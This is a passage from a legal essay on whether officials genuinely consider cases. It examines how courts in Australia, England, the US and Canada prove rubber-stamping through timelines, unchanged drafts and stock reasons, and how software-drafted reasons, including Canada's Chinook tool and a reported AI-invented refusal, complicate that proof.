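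The courts have kept the test but tried to limit it. According to the judges in Carrascalao, the court in SZJSS did not call the phrase inappropriate in its original setting, where an official applies a policy to an individual. The Carrascalao judges examined only how the minister had decided, and they insisted on clear evidence. In Plaintiff M1, the court left questions of weight to the official but confirmed that a court may still intervene if the official ignored or misunderstood a relevant fact or a substantial, clearly expressed argument. A judge can usually find such an error without saying what the outcome should have been.

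This answers most of the objection. A judge who asks whether the ventilator was "essential content" still has to form a view of what matters in a hardship claim, which is close to judging the merits. But she does not have to decide whether the woman should have been paid. If the official knew about the ventilator and still refused to pay, this challenge would fail, even if the refusal was heartless.

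Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, makes a different criticism, that once a court finds that an official did not genuinely consider a case, it should not go on to find that the official adequately considered parts of it. He accepts that the court in Carrascalao was right to set aside both decisions, because nobody could have properly considered so much material in the time. But he thinks it was illogical for the same court, in rejecting the men's other arguments, to find that the minister had considered a lawyer's submission and whether the national interest justified acting without notice.

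The argument is too broad as stated, because a person can read a short letter and skip the 350 pages around it. Some of the findings that Donnelly lists also concern only whether a conclusion was reasonably open to the minister, and a conclusion can be reasonable even if he reached it carelessly. Donnelly's argument about the evidence is stronger. The court relied on the signed reasons to find that the minister had thought about acting without notice. But the department had written those reasons in advance, and the court did not believe their statement that he had fully considered all the information. When software drafts the reasons, a court that relies on one sentence of the draft after rejecting another will need to explain why the sentence it accepts is more credible.

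### Whether there is a decision at all

Some lawyers would go further and say that there is no decision unless someone has thought about the case. They can cite the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the office to cancel the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. According to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, an officer entered information into a computer-based template. The resulting letter appeared to accept a smaller lump sum in full settlement of the tax and interest if he paid by 30 January 2015.

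He lost. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority agreed that the letter naturally read as full settlement, but held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest because no official had gone through a mental process to reach that conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but doubted that requiring one was always useful, for example where automated systems make decisions. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, he thought a document could still be a decision even if the official had meant something else. He also thought it artificial for the tax office to disown the part of the letter about interest while holding the taxpayer to the payment arrangement. An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed.

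Pintarich is less helpful against rubber-stamping than it first appears. The tax officer in that case had reached no conclusion about the interest, whereas a caseworker who presses "accept" on a proposal she hasn't read does intend the outcome to take effect. A court might regard that as a mental process, though a very poor one. Tickner requires much more, but it concerns a different question, whether an existing decision is lawful.

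The majority's rule could also hurt the people it might seem to protect. If a refusal that no official read is not a decision, neither is a grant that no official read, and a department could tell families months later that it had never awarded them their payments. Kerr's approach would treat both as decisions, so families could rely on their grants, and refused applicants could still challenge their refusals for lack of genuine consideration.

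### Similar demands in England and Canada

English judges do not generally use the Australian phrase, but they make similar demands in particular settings. Under British Oxygen, an authority with a policy must remain willing to listen, and a body that consults the public must conscientiously take the responses into account. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal held that a minister relying on a summary need not know everything relevant, but must know enough to avoid leaving out anything the law requires him to consider. The court refused to treat him as knowing whatever his civil servants knew. On that approach, an English official could hardly claim to have considered a fact just because it was stored on the department's computer.

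The Supreme Court of Canada said in Walters v Essex County Board of Education (1973) that a board with a duty to consider a report must at least have the report before it. Canadian courts now look mainly at the reasons an official gives. In Canada v Vavilov (2019), the Supreme Court said that if an official fails to grapple meaningfully with a party's central arguments, a court may question whether the official was alert to the matter at all.

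## Proof from time, volume and unchanged drafts

Officials who never considered a case rarely admit it, and their signed reasons usually say that they did consider it. Claimants have therefore tried to prove it indirectly, by showing how long the official had, how much there was to read and whether the official changed anything in the draft. The most instructive attempts come from Australia, where immigration ministers personally cancelled visas based on files that their department had prepared. These cases didn't involve a recommendation tool, but someone challenging a decision made with one would need the same kinds of evidence.

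### Forty-three minutes in Brisbane

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, and ordered their immediate release from detention. Both men had come to Australia as children and had long criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. Four hours later they were still in detention, and the minister cancelled their visas again. When they challenged the new decisions, the Federal Court of Australia reconstructed the evening's events almost to the minute.

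The department had expected to lose. More than two weeks earlier, the minister's chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the men's release, and had said how important "the success of this policy" was to the minister. On the day itself, an official told colleagues that the minister should see only the final versions of the new papers. The judges inferred that the minister had not seen or discussed any drafts, so he could not have started on the papers early. The remaining evidence came from emails, texts and signatures.

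- 7:37 pm: Carrascalao's papers, about 370 pages, reached the minister's Brisbane office by email.
- 7:43 pm: Taulahi's papers, about 330 pages, followed.
- 7:49 pm: One of the minister's staff texted the department that he should have it "sorted in 40 min".
- 8:08 pm: The department sent a corrected version of Carrascalao's papers, because the first contained typing errors.
- 8:18 pm: The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa.
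- 8:25 pm: He cancelled Carrascalao's.

The judges allowed five minutes for printing and collating each set of papers. If the minister dealt with Taulahi's case without interruption, he had at most 30 minutes for it and 13 for Carrascalao's. Nobody had told the court how he actually divided his time, but the judges thought 43 minutes was too short for both cases however he divided it.

That works out at less than four seconds a page, but the judges did not say the minister had to read every page. The department's two submissions and the two sets of draft reasons came to 41 pages, which a quick reader could finish in 43 minutes. The minister also had to decide whether he needed the attachments, choose between the options and complete the forms by hand. The draft reasons repeatedly stated that he had "noted", "considered" or "accepted" a particular matter. The judges took each of these statements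 as a claim that he had engaged with the matter and reached a view on it, and thought that reaching so many views would take considerable time. A department that adds more of these phrases to a draft to protect the decision may therefore make it easier to attack, because the official would have needed more time to do the thinking described.

The minister argued that he already knew both cases because he had cancelled the same visas in April and May. The judges gave this little weight because seven or eight months had passed, he offered no evidence of what he remembered, and he had relied on confidential information the first time but not the second. His signed reasons stated that he had given "full consideration" to all the information. The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but held that his belief was not decisive when he had not had enough time to do so.

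Few claimants will have such a complete timeline. Carrascalao and Taulahi had one partly because the court's chief justice had ordered the government to explain why the men were still detained after the court ordered their release.

### What silence proves

The minister relied on affidavits from four departmental officers, but neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence. The judges held this against him under the rule in Jones v Dunkel (1959). In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), judges of the Federal Court of Australia explained that if a party fails to call an obvious witness without explanation, the court may infer that the witness would not have helped that party. The court may also be more confident in drawing an unfavourable inference that the other evidence already supports. But it may not use the rule to fill a gap in the evidence or to turn a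 guess into a finding.

An earlier case shows how much else a claimant needs. In 1994 the minister for Aboriginal affairs stopped Mr and Mrs Douglas from extending their crocodile farm near Broome, on land that Aboriginal people had asked him to protect. The couple and the state of Western Australia successfully challenged his decision, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed his appeal in 1996. The statute, the same one as in Tickner, required him to consider the public representations himself, which would have taken some days. They were in his office, and there was no evidence that he had been there until the day before he signed.

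The minister's adviser testified that he had read the representations on the minister's behalf, and that the minister normally read everything. The trial judge thought the case was close to the borderline and adjourned so that the minister could provide more evidence, but he provided none. The appeal judges said that his silence did not in itself prove that he had ignored the representations. It mattered because the timetable already suggested that he had not read them, and he was the person who could have contradicted that.

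So an authority risks little by not answering a bare accusation, but leaving a timetable like this one unanswered is a serious risk. Evidence that an official usually reads everything is also a weak answer if the claimant can show that the official could not have done so in this case.

English judges may draw similar inferences. Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority (1998) was a negligence case in which a doctor stayed away from the trial. The Court of Appeal also required the claimant to have some evidence on the point before a judge could draw an inference.

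### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

Frederick Chetcuti moved from Malta to Australia in 1948, when he was two. In March 2017, he was finishing a 24-year sentence for murdering his wife when the immigration minister cancelled his visa. The minister later agreed that the court should quash this decision, and planned to replace it immediately. On the morning of 14 August, about 130 pages were on the minister's desk by 9:16. At 10:14 a departmental lawyer told the minister's office that the court had quashed the first decision, and at 10:25 the minister signed the second.

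If the minister began reading at 9:16, he had 69 minutes, but if he waited for the lawyer's email, he had 11. Both sides accepted that 11 minutes was too short. The trial judge had taken more than 20 minutes to read 46 of the pages when he had to rule on a government claim that they were confidential. At that speed the whole bundle would take at least 57 minutes, so the minister could have finished it only if he had started almost as soon as it arrived.

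Chetcuti represented himself at the trial. He obtained the department's emails by serving a notice requiring the minister to produce documents, but the emails did not show when the minister had started reading. The trial judge held that Chetcuti had to prove that the minister had started late, and that he had not proved it.

On appeal, Justices Murphy and Rangiah decided that the minister had probably started after 10:14. In its submission, the department had asked him to consider the papers after the court case ended, and the lawyer had written in an email that the minister was "now able to consider" them. Some evidence suggested that he had started earlier, including an entry in a document system that described the papers as something for him to consider while he waited.

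The two judges were particularly influenced by a mistake in the decision record. The minister stated that he had considered information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf, but there was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti about the new decision. The judges reasoned that a minister who had spent enough time on the papers would probably have noticed and corrected the mistake.

Murphy and Rangiah also applied Jones v Dunkel to the minister's failure to call Ms McGill, the officer who liaised between the department and his office. She could probably have told the court whether he was at his desk that morning and when he began to read. Australian judges have often accepted that ministers are too busy to be cross-examined about their decisions, and Murphy and Rangiah left open whether the minister's own failure to testify should count against him.

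Justice O'Callaghan dissented. The minister had agreed to the quashing and knew it was coming, so O'Callaghan thought the minister had probably used the time to prepare. The judge also thought the mistaken words were a standard formula that nobody had deleted, and were no evidence of how long the minister had spent reading.

O'Callaghan seems right about the formula, since even a careful reader of 130 pages might not stop to edit a printed form. Chetcuti's lawyers had pointed to a mistake that was better evidence that the minister had not read the papers, but the majority did not rely on it. One attachment recorded that an earlier minister had considered cancelling Chetcuti's visa and had decided not to. The signed reasons mentioned only that Chetcuti had received formal warnings. A minister who had read the attachment would have had a reason to correct the omission, because the earlier decision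 counted in Chetcuti's favour.

The majority's conclusion is easier to defend on the basis of the emails and Ms McGill's absence. Justice Charlesworth had relied on similar evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Burgess v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), where the minister cancelled a visa about 20 minutes after a court had quashed his earlier decision. Every communication in that case indicated that his advisers intended him to wait for the court's order. She found that he had spent no more than 15 minutes on the papers, which was not enough.

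The page counts in these cases may carry less weight now. In Chetcuti the minister's barrister declined to argue that the minister could rely on the department's summary, and accepted that he had to read most of the bundle. Since McQueen, a minister would probably make that argument. The submission and draft reasons were 18 pages long and would have taken about eight minutes to read at the trial judge's speed, so a government lawyer would now have grounds to dispute that 11 minutes was too short.

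In Carrascalao, the court relied on both the number of pages and the number of views the minister claimed to have reached. The same lawyer could point out that the 41 pages of submissions and draft reasons would take about 18 minutes to read at that speed. But the department had asked the minister to decide after considering "all of the material", and under McQueen he would at least have had to think about whether to open the attachments.

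### Fifteen months of unchanged drafts

Moses Folau, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since childhood, lost his visa after a conviction for a violent assault. His lawyers tried to use the minister's whole record to prove rubber-stamping. They served a notice to admit, which lists alleged facts and gives the other side 14 days to dispute them. In it, they alleged that other people had written the minister's reasons every time he personally refused or cancelled a visa on character grounds, and that he had never made or requested a change to them.

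In the Federal Court of Australia case *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister's lawyers replied that he neither admitted nor disputed signing every such draft unchanged from his appointment in December 2014 until he cancelled Folau's visa in March 2016. The court's rules treated that reply as an admission for the purposes of the case.

Folau accepted that a minister may adopt someone else's draft if it reflects his actual reasons. But these decisions involve many value judgments, such as how much risk the public should tolerate and how much weight to give a child's interests. Two people who reach the same result would hardly ever get there by identical steps. A draft might match the minister's reasoning once by coincidence, but not every time for 15 months. Folau concluded that the minister had probably read drafts, found them defensible and signed them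 without exercising his own judgment.

All three judges rejected the challenge. Justice Collier thought that adopting a draft unchanged did not show a failure to decide, and she could not infer from the evidence the kind of haste found in Carrascalao. Justices Murphy and Burley, though, said that the minister could not "merely rubber stamp" the department's reasons, and had to decide that a draft accurately reflected his own reasons before he adopted it. They called his practice a cause for concern and accepted that it was some evidence in Folau's favour.

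The minister had received all the relevant papers, chosen to deal with the case personally, marked the option to cancel and signed the reasons as his own. The two judges regarded these as, in effect, express statements that he had made the decision for those reasons, and did not think the admission outweighed them.

The minister had signed similar statements about Carrascalao and Taulahi, but the timeline in those cases made the statements hard to believe. Folau could not point to a similar timeline, because the department had briefed the minister before 3 March 2016 and he signed on 17 March, which gave him at least two weeks. Folau could show that the drafts never changed, but not how the minister had read them.

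His argument also left out the possibility that a minister may come to a draft undecided, find its reasoning persuasive and adopt it. The reasons are then his own, although he did not think of them first, and he may not want to change the wording. This is less plausible when it happens every time, but it does not require the run of coincidences that Folau described.

The evidence had another weakness, which the judges did not mention. The admission covered only refusals and cancellations, and the department had drafted Folau's reasons for use if the minister decided to cancel. If he had rejected the department's case in other files and let people keep their visas, the admission would not have included those files. It therefore proved that he never edited a draft that supported the outcome he chose, but it did not prove that he always chose the outcome the department had prepared for. Anyone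 making a similar argument against a recommendation tool should ask for every case in which the tool made a recommendation, including those where the official did not follow it.

Murphy and Burley suggested that a more detailed notice to admit, or interrogatories (written questions the other side must answer), might fill such a gap in another case. Useful questions would include when the official received the file, what else she decided that day, which documents she opened and how often she rejected the proposed outcome.

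### The American rule against asking

American claimants may not be allowed to ask an official such questions at all. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments. In Morgan v United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to have this allegation examined, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could take and analyse the evidence, but the person who decided had to consider it.

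The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. By 1941 the agents had questioned the Secretary in court about how far he had studied the record and how he had consulted his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may question a judge about how she reached a judgment and he thought officials deserved the same protection. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but claimants lost the most direct way of proving that they hadn't.

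The court set out two exceptions in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe (1971), in which Memphis residents opposed a highway through a public park. The Secretary of Transportation could fund the highway only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, but he had made no formal findings on whether one existed. The court held that judges should review the decision on the record the Secretary had at the time, not on explanations written later for the lawsuit. A claimant can question an official who made findings at the time about her thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If she made no findings, questioning her may be the only way to review the decision effectively.

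The exceptions for bad faith and missing findings are little help against rubber-stamping. The bad-faith exception suits a case like Department of Commerce v New York (2019), where the Supreme Court concluded that the government had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A caseworker who accepts a proposal unread has not usually invented a false reason for it. The exception for missing findings would be harder to use if software attached findings to every decision when the official accepted it, which it can do.

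In Albathani v INS (2003), records showed that the immigration appeals board member who rejected Albathani's asylum appeal decided more than 50 cases that day, or one every ten minutes over nine hours. A federal appeals court held that this did not prove the member had skipped the required review, but said that evidence of systematic violations would have made it a different case.

Frankfurter's concern has some merit, because officials who expected cross-examination on every decision would have less time to make them. But the Australian judges compared the amount of reading with the time available, which didn't require questioning anyone about private thoughts, and the government chose whether to call a witness in reply. An American court could make the same comparison using computer records without breaking the 1941 rule. The official record of the decision may not include those computer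 records, however, and in that case a claimant would first have to persuade the court to look beyond it.

### Eight minutes a file

Suppose the caseworker with sixty files a day refuses a hardship payment, and the applicant claims that the caseworker never considered the case. Under the Australian approach, the applicant needs evidence of when the caseworker opened and closed the file, how much she had to read and what else she did that day. It also helps the applicant if neither the caseworker nor a colleague explains what happened.

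The applicant could have better evidence of time than Chetcuti did. Many systems can record when a user opens a file, which documents she views and when she presses "accept". If the log shows that the caseworker accepted the proposal 40 seconds after opening a 50-page file, without opening the applicant's letter, the authority has a great deal to explain. A long interval proves less, because the file may have been open on her screen while she was doing something else.

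Without a log for that file, the applicant has only the eight-minute average, which does not show how long the caseworker spent on any one file. The caseworker might have spent two minutes on each of 50 simple files and 38 minutes on each of the other ten. The court in Carrascalao did not face this problem because there were only two files, and the total time was too short to consider both.

The applicant could try the same method on the whole day. At the speed of the trial judge in Chetcuti, the caseworker could read about 1,100 pages in eight hours if she did nothing else. If each file had 50 pages, she could finish 22 of the 60. A file picked at random would then have about a 63% chance of being among the 38 she could not finish, which looks like proof on the balance of probabilities.

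An Australian court would probably want more than the 63% figure. The majority in Chetcuti quoted a passage from Jones v Dunkel that requires some fact giving a reason "special to the particular case" for thinking that the event happened. The 63% applies equally to every applicant that day, including the 22 whose files the caseworker may have read with care. A single detail from the applicant's own file could supply that reason, for example if the refusal overlooked the ventilator mentioned in her letter.

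How much the caseworker must read depends on what the law requires her to know, not on the size of the file. If McQueen applies to her and the tool gives her an accurate two-page account of everything essential, eight minutes may be plenty. If it gives her only a score, she has to get the facts from the file, and at the judge's speed she could read about 18 pages in that time. Her experience may make her faster, but the authority should have to show that it did, just as the minister in Carrascalao needed evidence of what he remembered.

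Her workload matters mainly because it makes the short review harder for the authority to explain. If she had only five files that day, the authority could suggest that she had read this one earlier or returned to it later. With sixty, she had little time to do either. The applicant should also ask for the manager's targets, which would show whether the authority had planned for eight minutes a file or the caseworker had hurried.

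A caseworker who stays silent cannot easily use the excuse that courts accept from ministers, that explaining their decisions in court would take them away from running a government department. In England, the authority's duty of candour should also lead it to explain how she reached the decision. But after thousands of similar files, she may not remember this one by the time anyone asks. She could then describe only her usual practice, and the court would have to weigh that against the log.

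## Reasons as proof, and reasons written by software

Canadian judges start with the reasons an official gave, and seldom consider how long the official spent on the file. If the reasons address the applicant's main evidence, judges accept that the official considered it. Canada's Federal Court has applied this method to many visa refusals that officers prepared with Chinook, the immigration department's Excel-based program. The method relies on the assumption that an official must read a file to write sensibly about it, which was safe until software could also write reasons.

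### What Chinook shows the officer

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) piloted Chinook in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to IRCC's briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022). Officers can choose to use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It shows an applicant's details from the department's main case system in one place, so officers do not have to load several screens over what may be a poor internet connection. In December 2020, the department studied a sample of overseas offices and found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30%.

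The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes two of Chinook's modules. Module 3 sorts details such as age and marital status into columns, and officers can open the applicant's documents alongside it. They make their decisions in Module 4, which contains the stock reasons for refusal. Meurrens on Immigration quotes an on-screen message from a court affidavit that warns officers that Chinook does not replace reviewing documents. The message also tells them to write an individual note if the "refusal notes generator" does not reflect their reasons. Whoever wrote it evidently recognized that officers might sign reasons that were not their own.

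An officer may also see a risk indicator, which warns of a trend the department has noticed. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) explains that officers in the field propose these indicators, along with keywords that can help an applicant, such as one for someone who needs a quick answer because of a wedding. According to the evidence in Mehrara, a separate tool also scans all incoming temporary applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past cases that ended badly, for example where officers later concluded that a student had misrepresented something. The department can approve new indicators based on what the tool finds. If no indicator applies, the case record shows "N/A". The department keeps the keywords secret so that fraudsters cannot exploit them, and it does not track globally how often officers see them.

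IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, although the program has a decision-maker module, as The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reported. The claim seems fair for the columns in Module 3. It is less convincing for the rest of the program, because a warning about an applicant and ready-made refusal text give an officer some encouragement to refuse, even if nothing on the screen recommends it.

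In 2022 the department told the committee that officers review "all client-submitted information". The 2024 briefing repeats the sentence without the word "all". The change may mean nothing, but most of the litigation has been about whether officers read everything.

### Four judgments in ten weeks

Ocran, a 2022 test case, should have settled whether the department's court record was incomplete without the Chinook spreadsheets, which the department had not kept. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open. Four judgments on Chinook followed between the end of March and early June 2023.

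In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Majid Haghshenas argued that AI, in the form of the software Chinook, had produced the refusal of his work permit. Justice Brown of the Federal Court rejected this argument. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which the immigration department disputes, but found that an officer had made the decision. He held that the court had to review whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used, because doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

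Brown's answer does not resolve the problem of rubber-stamping. A caseworker who signs sixty proposals unread has also made decisions, in the sense that no software signed them, and whether she considered the cases is a question about process. The result is easier to defend than Brown's reasoning, because the officer's notes suggest that somebody had read Haghshenas's business plan. The officer who refused him had noted that the plan forecast more than $540,000 in first-year profit without naming a client, and that it had no warehouse space for equipment.

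Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner from Iran, argued that Chinook lets officers produce notes in a fraction of the time a proper review would take. In *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Ahmed of the Federal Court replied that Raja had no evidence linking the tool to any unfairness in his own case. Other judges have since said much the same. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later case in which the court called a family's complaint about Chinook speculation. The court saw nothing odd in the near-identical refusals, since the family members had all relied on the same documents.

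But the officer in Raja's case wrongly stated in the notes that the company's articles of incorporation did not list Raja as a director. Ahmed considered the error minor. In Chetcuti, the two judges in the majority had treated an uncorrected standard formula as a sign of haste, which was arguably weaker evidence than misdescribing a particular document. However, Ahmed had no timeline to consider alongside the error, and the refusal did not depend on it alone.

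Justice Grammond decided the other two cases within a week of each other. In the Federal Court's *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of stock statements that seemed to come from Chinook. Grammond did not object to stock text itself, but said a court must be satisfied that the officer had thought about the facts. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA in Canada, and his employer had promised him a higher position afterwards. The officer objected that the employer's letter did not mention a pay rise and that Safarian had held the same job for seven years. Grammond found these reasons "devoid of logic". At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason, that the promised job seemed to involve the same duties as the current one, but Grammond would not accept it because the officer's notes did not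 mention it.

Kimia Khosravi's case comes closest to a finding of rubber-stamping. She had left engineering for tourism, and she applied to study hotel and tourism management because she planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer answered her study plan with three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant given her earlier studies and work. In *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court pointed out that she had studied a different field and that guiding tourists is different from running a hotel. He said the officer needed to explain the objection, "perhaps in one sentence". Because the officer had not done so, he believed that the officer "simply did not consider the facts". It looked to him as though the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the boxes that matched them. He did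 not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

Grammond reached this conclusion from only Khosravi's study plan and the officer's three sentences, without any evidence of time or workload. The Australian claimants had needed emails, timestamps and a missing witness.

### The fettering claim in Mehrara

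Fatemah Mehrara had studied chemical engineering in Iran and run a production business that stopped operating during the pandemic. To start again, she applied to take a master's degree in global management at a Canadian university, and she planned to bring her son. An officer refused them both and, according to the case record, had used the software tool Chinook.

Her lawyers had the kind of evidence that Raja had lacked. They filed a 1,105-page affidavit from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches government automation, and the officer had to undergo cross-examination, which an American claimant could seldom have arranged. They argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, pointing out that the officer had not produced her user manuals and that her affidavit resembled another officer's in a similar case. They also relied on their own calculation of how much time she'd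 had for the file.

Justice Battista called the claim "speculative". He saw no connection between missing manuals and the officer's ability to decide independently, and thought a lawyer who helped draft the affidavits might have chosen the similar wording. He rejected the estimate of time because it rested on untested assumptions and the government disputed it. The estimate had the same defect as the hardship caseworker's eight-minute average. Battista's explanation for the similar wording is reasonable, but it makes the affidavits less useful to the government, because if a lawyer supplied the words, they are weaker evidence of what the officer remembers doing.

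The lawyers also asked Battista to drop the presumption, in all Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence in front of them. He refused. The presumption is old, and without it officials would have to list and analyse every document. It puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but he said the burden should not be onerous where the evidence is important. An applicant need only compare that evidence with the reasons, because the presence or absence of an analysis there is enough to establish whether the official considered it.

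Mehrara won on that comparison. The officer had written that her ties to Iran would weaken because her son was travelling with her, but had not explained why leaving her spouse behind would give her less reason to return. The officer also did not see why a self-employed person would want to study, although Mehrara's plan described the skills she lacked and how the course would teach them. Battista sent both applications to a different officer.

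The dispute about records mattered more for later cases. The department deletes everything Chinook generates each day, except what officers enter in the main case system. Mehrara's lawyers argued that the court could not do its job without the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. Battista disagreed, because Mehrara's complaint was about a mismatch between her evidence and the reasons, and he had both. Mehrara's record showed "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The working notes resembled sticky notes, and the final reasons had replaced them. The notes were evidence of how the officer had thought, but Battista considered an official's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". In Australia, by contrast, what went on in the official's mind is what a claimant has to disprove.

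Battista qualified this in paragraph 69. The record was complete in this case but might not be in others, "particularly in applications where risk indicators are present". Daily deletion therefore "may not reflect best practice". He added that the principle that officials must justify their use of public power would be hollow if nobody had a basic understanding of how they used it.

*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on Mehrara from Administrative Law Matters, says applicants are entitled to learn "not much at all" about the technology behind a refusal. It reads the case as requiring some indication in the reasons themselves that officials used a tool in a way that might make the decision unlawful. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that applicants have to show how the technology affected the outcome but often cannot get the information they need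 to do so. With Chinook, the department may have deleted that information on the day of the decision.

### Rulings since Mehrara

No court seems to have taken up Battista's invitation yet. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, a July 2026 survey of the case law by the lawyers Karas and Asadi (2026), discusses no Chinook ruling later than Mehrara. A judgment on a file that carried a risk indicator would be the most useful, because the officer would have received a warning from outside the application and the court would have to ask what she did with it.

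Global News reports that immigration cases brought to the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, said the department refused one of her clients a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada. The client's partner was Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family were in the Philippines. Reddy concluded that nobody had properly reviewed the file, the same inference Grammond drew in Khosravi.

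Judges do not always infer from stock reasons that an officer overlooked the evidence. In the Federal Court case *Shaterhosseini v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026), an officer had refused an Iranian man's application to visit his partner and children in Vancouver. The officer's short notes used stock language and stated that he "did not have significant family ties outside Canada", although his form listed two parents and four siblings in Iran. Justice Ngo upheld the refusal because the applicant had pointed to no further evidence about those ties, and because the officer could reasonably think that a man whose partner and children live in Canada might stay there. The judgment does not mention Chinook. The officer could have written the same notes without looking at the list of relatives, or after looking at it and deciding that parents and siblings mattered less than children.

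In *Bista*, another 2026 case, a woman from Nepal wanted to study digital marketing in Montreal. The officer listed the relevant factors, then simply declared that she had not shown how the course would help her career or that she would leave Canada afterwards. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*, the court sent the application back because the government's lawyer could not replace the officer's reasons with new ones.

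### What a relevant sentence proves

Under Battista's rule, the court infers that an official did not consider important evidence if her reasons do not address it, and that she did if they analyse it. The second inference depends on who could have written the analysis. In Haghshenas, the officer noted the missing warehouse in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so a person had almost certainly read the business plan. A language model can now produce the same comment from the same plan, as well as the one sentence that Grammond wanted in Khosravi.

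Suppose the hardship caseworker's tool drafts reasons as well as recommending outcomes. The woman whose son depends on a ventilator receives a refusal that mentions the ventilator, explains that her supplier has a scheme for customers with medical equipment, and concludes that she can apply there first. The caseworker pressed "accept" without reading the letter or the draft. Under the Canadian method, the refusal looks better than most that people write without help, and the applicant would probably lose a challenge to it.

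Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of 100 officers read the file. Without software, 63 of these readers write reasons that answer the applicant's main point, and so do three of the other officers, by luck. A court that sees such reasons can be about 95% confident that the officer read the file, since 63 of the 66 did. If all 100 officers instead use a program that always answers the main point, the court's confidence falls to 70%, the same as if it had not seen the reasons. Good reasons would no longer count in an official's favour, although poor ones would still count against her.

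Canadian courts review the justification for a decision and not the thoughts behind it. A government lawyer might therefore argue that none of this matters in Canada, because an applicant who receives a sound answer to her main argument has received what the law promises. The argument has some force, since a careful explanation is worth more to an applicant than a careless official's full attention. But Canadian judges also defer to visa officers, and in Haghshenas, Brown said that the officers' decisions deserve respect partly because of their experience and knowledge of local conditions. If an officer only signed the decision, the officer's experience did not influence it and gives the court no reason to defer.

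The rulings against lawyers who offer new reasons create another difficulty for the government. In Safarian, Grammond refused to consider a plausible argument because nobody knew whether the officer had relied on it. Software may also draft reasons that are plausible but played no part in the officer's thinking. The officer signs the draft when she decides, whereas the lawyer invents an argument months later. Signing can make the draft her own, as Australian courts have accepted for ministers, but only if it gives her actual reasons, and she can hardly have adopted reasons she never read.

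### A scientist refused for the wrong job

In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé. In a newspaper column, Powell (2026) describes her as a research fellow at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department said that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. It listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming, according to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset that quotes the Toronto Star. The Star believed that this was the first refusal in which the department explicitly mentioned using generative AI to support its processing.

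The post states as fact that an AI assistant invented the duties. That is likely, but an official could have caused the same error by pasting text from someone else's file, and none of the accounts reports a court ruling on what happened. Ms Ziaie, a lawyer quoted in Peoples Gazette (2026), called the system "a black box". In July the department confirmed that it uses AI to write summaries for officers, but repeated its assurance of a full human review (Alota, *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*).

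Whatever the cause, the letter is strong evidence that no person fully reviewed this file. Anyone who had compared the listed duties with an immunologist's application would have noticed that they belonged to a different occupation. The reasons in Khosravi looked suspicious because they were general enough to fit hundreds of people, but Adé's were so detailed that a judge who saw only the letter would have had no reason to doubt that an officer had studied her employment history.

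Only the false facts revealed that officers had not read the refusals. Such errors will become rarer as the software improves, even if officers still don't read what it writes. If a tool invents a fact in one refusal out of ten, a department that never reads them will soon have sent many embarrassing letters. If it invents a fact in one out of ten thousand, the same department will seem conscientious, and nearly all its applicants will have no visible error to complain about.

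### Five minutes for an appeal in Nevada

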